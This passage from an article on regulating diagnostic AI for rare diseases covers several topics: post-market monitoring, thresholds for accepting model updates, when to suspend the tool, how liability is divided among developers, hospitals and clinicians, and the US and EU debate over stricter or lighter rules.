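Hospitals need ways to monitor the model that don't depend on the final diagnosis. Each month, specialists can review a random sample of the diseases the model removed from its differential diagnosis lists. Software can track the length of these lists, how often doctors restore a disease, and how often the image model calls a scan normal when the radiologist doesn't. A sudden change in any of these measures doesn't prove harm, but it can prompt a review within days.

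### When to switch the tool off

There is no standard threshold for reassessing an AI-enabled medical device. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA asked in 2025 what should trigger a reassessment. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI again covered monitoring after sale.

A hospital could use the fixed test set to decide whether to accept an update. Suppose the set has 300 cases in which the right disease was on the model's list before the test results were added, and the current version drops it in about 2% of them, or six cases, when the results are added. The hospital could reject any update that drops it in 12 or more. An update whose true drop rate was still 2% would be rejected by chance only about one time in 50, while one with a true rate of 5% would be rejected about four times in five. A lower limit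 would catch more bad updates but also reject more good ones.

Hospitals also need rules for responding to single events during live use. If the tool removes a dangerous, treatable disease from its list and the patient turns out to have it, the hospital should suspend automatic removal until it understands why. The tool could still add and reorder candidates. The hospital should stop the whole tool if it uses data from the wrong patient or its log fails, since nobody could trust or check its output. A named person must be able to stop the tool at any hour, and doctors must be able to work without it.

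### Who answers for a mistake

US provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, tells MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but, in her experience, don't always do so. She expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

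Responsibility should follow control over the cause. The examples below show a reasonable division, though courts may decide differently.

| Cause of the missed disease | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The image model misses a clear abnormality on a type of scan it was sold to read | Developer |
| The company changes the model without notice | Developer |
| The hospital changes its cortisol assay and doesn't retest | Hospital |
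| The hospital gives a doctor 60 lists to approve in a day | Hospital |
| The doctor ignores a radiologist's abnormal report displayed beside the list | Clinician |

In the United States, a patient suing a developer would usually rely on state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and makes it easier to claim against a developer for a defect. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

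Clinicians shouldn't bear all the risk just because they signed off on a suggestion. The US exemption depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a suggestion, but in experiments they often accepted wrong advice even when they had time and an explanation.

### Stricter or lighter rules

That evidence is the first argument for stricter rules. US rules also distinguish between tools more by type of input than by possible harm. A text-only tool that misreads a cortisol value can drop adrenoleukodystrophy from the differential, and a boy with the disease would be no better off than if another tool had misread his MRI. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still warn that diagnostic outputs may endanger patients without proper validation.

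Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay harms patients. People with rare diseases already wait years for a diagnosis, and some diseases have too few patients for a trial large enough to prove safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) records complaints that the 2022 guidance added conditions without a basis in the statute and held back useful software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Doctors who can't get an approved tool may also turn to a general chatbot that keeps no log for the hospital.

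Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* opened a wider debate in August 2026 but changed no policy. It proposes rating devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. MedTech Dive reports that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

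That trade only partly suits rare diseases. It would get tools to patients sooner, but monitoring would be slowest to detect the most serious error, which is removing the correct disease from the list of candidates. It would be better to rate tools by whether they add diseases to the list or remove them. Software that only adds candidates for a doctor to consider could reach clinics with modest evidence and close monitoring of the extra tests it leads to. If software removes candidates, its developers should first have to show that it rarely removes the correct one, whether it reads scans or typed results.
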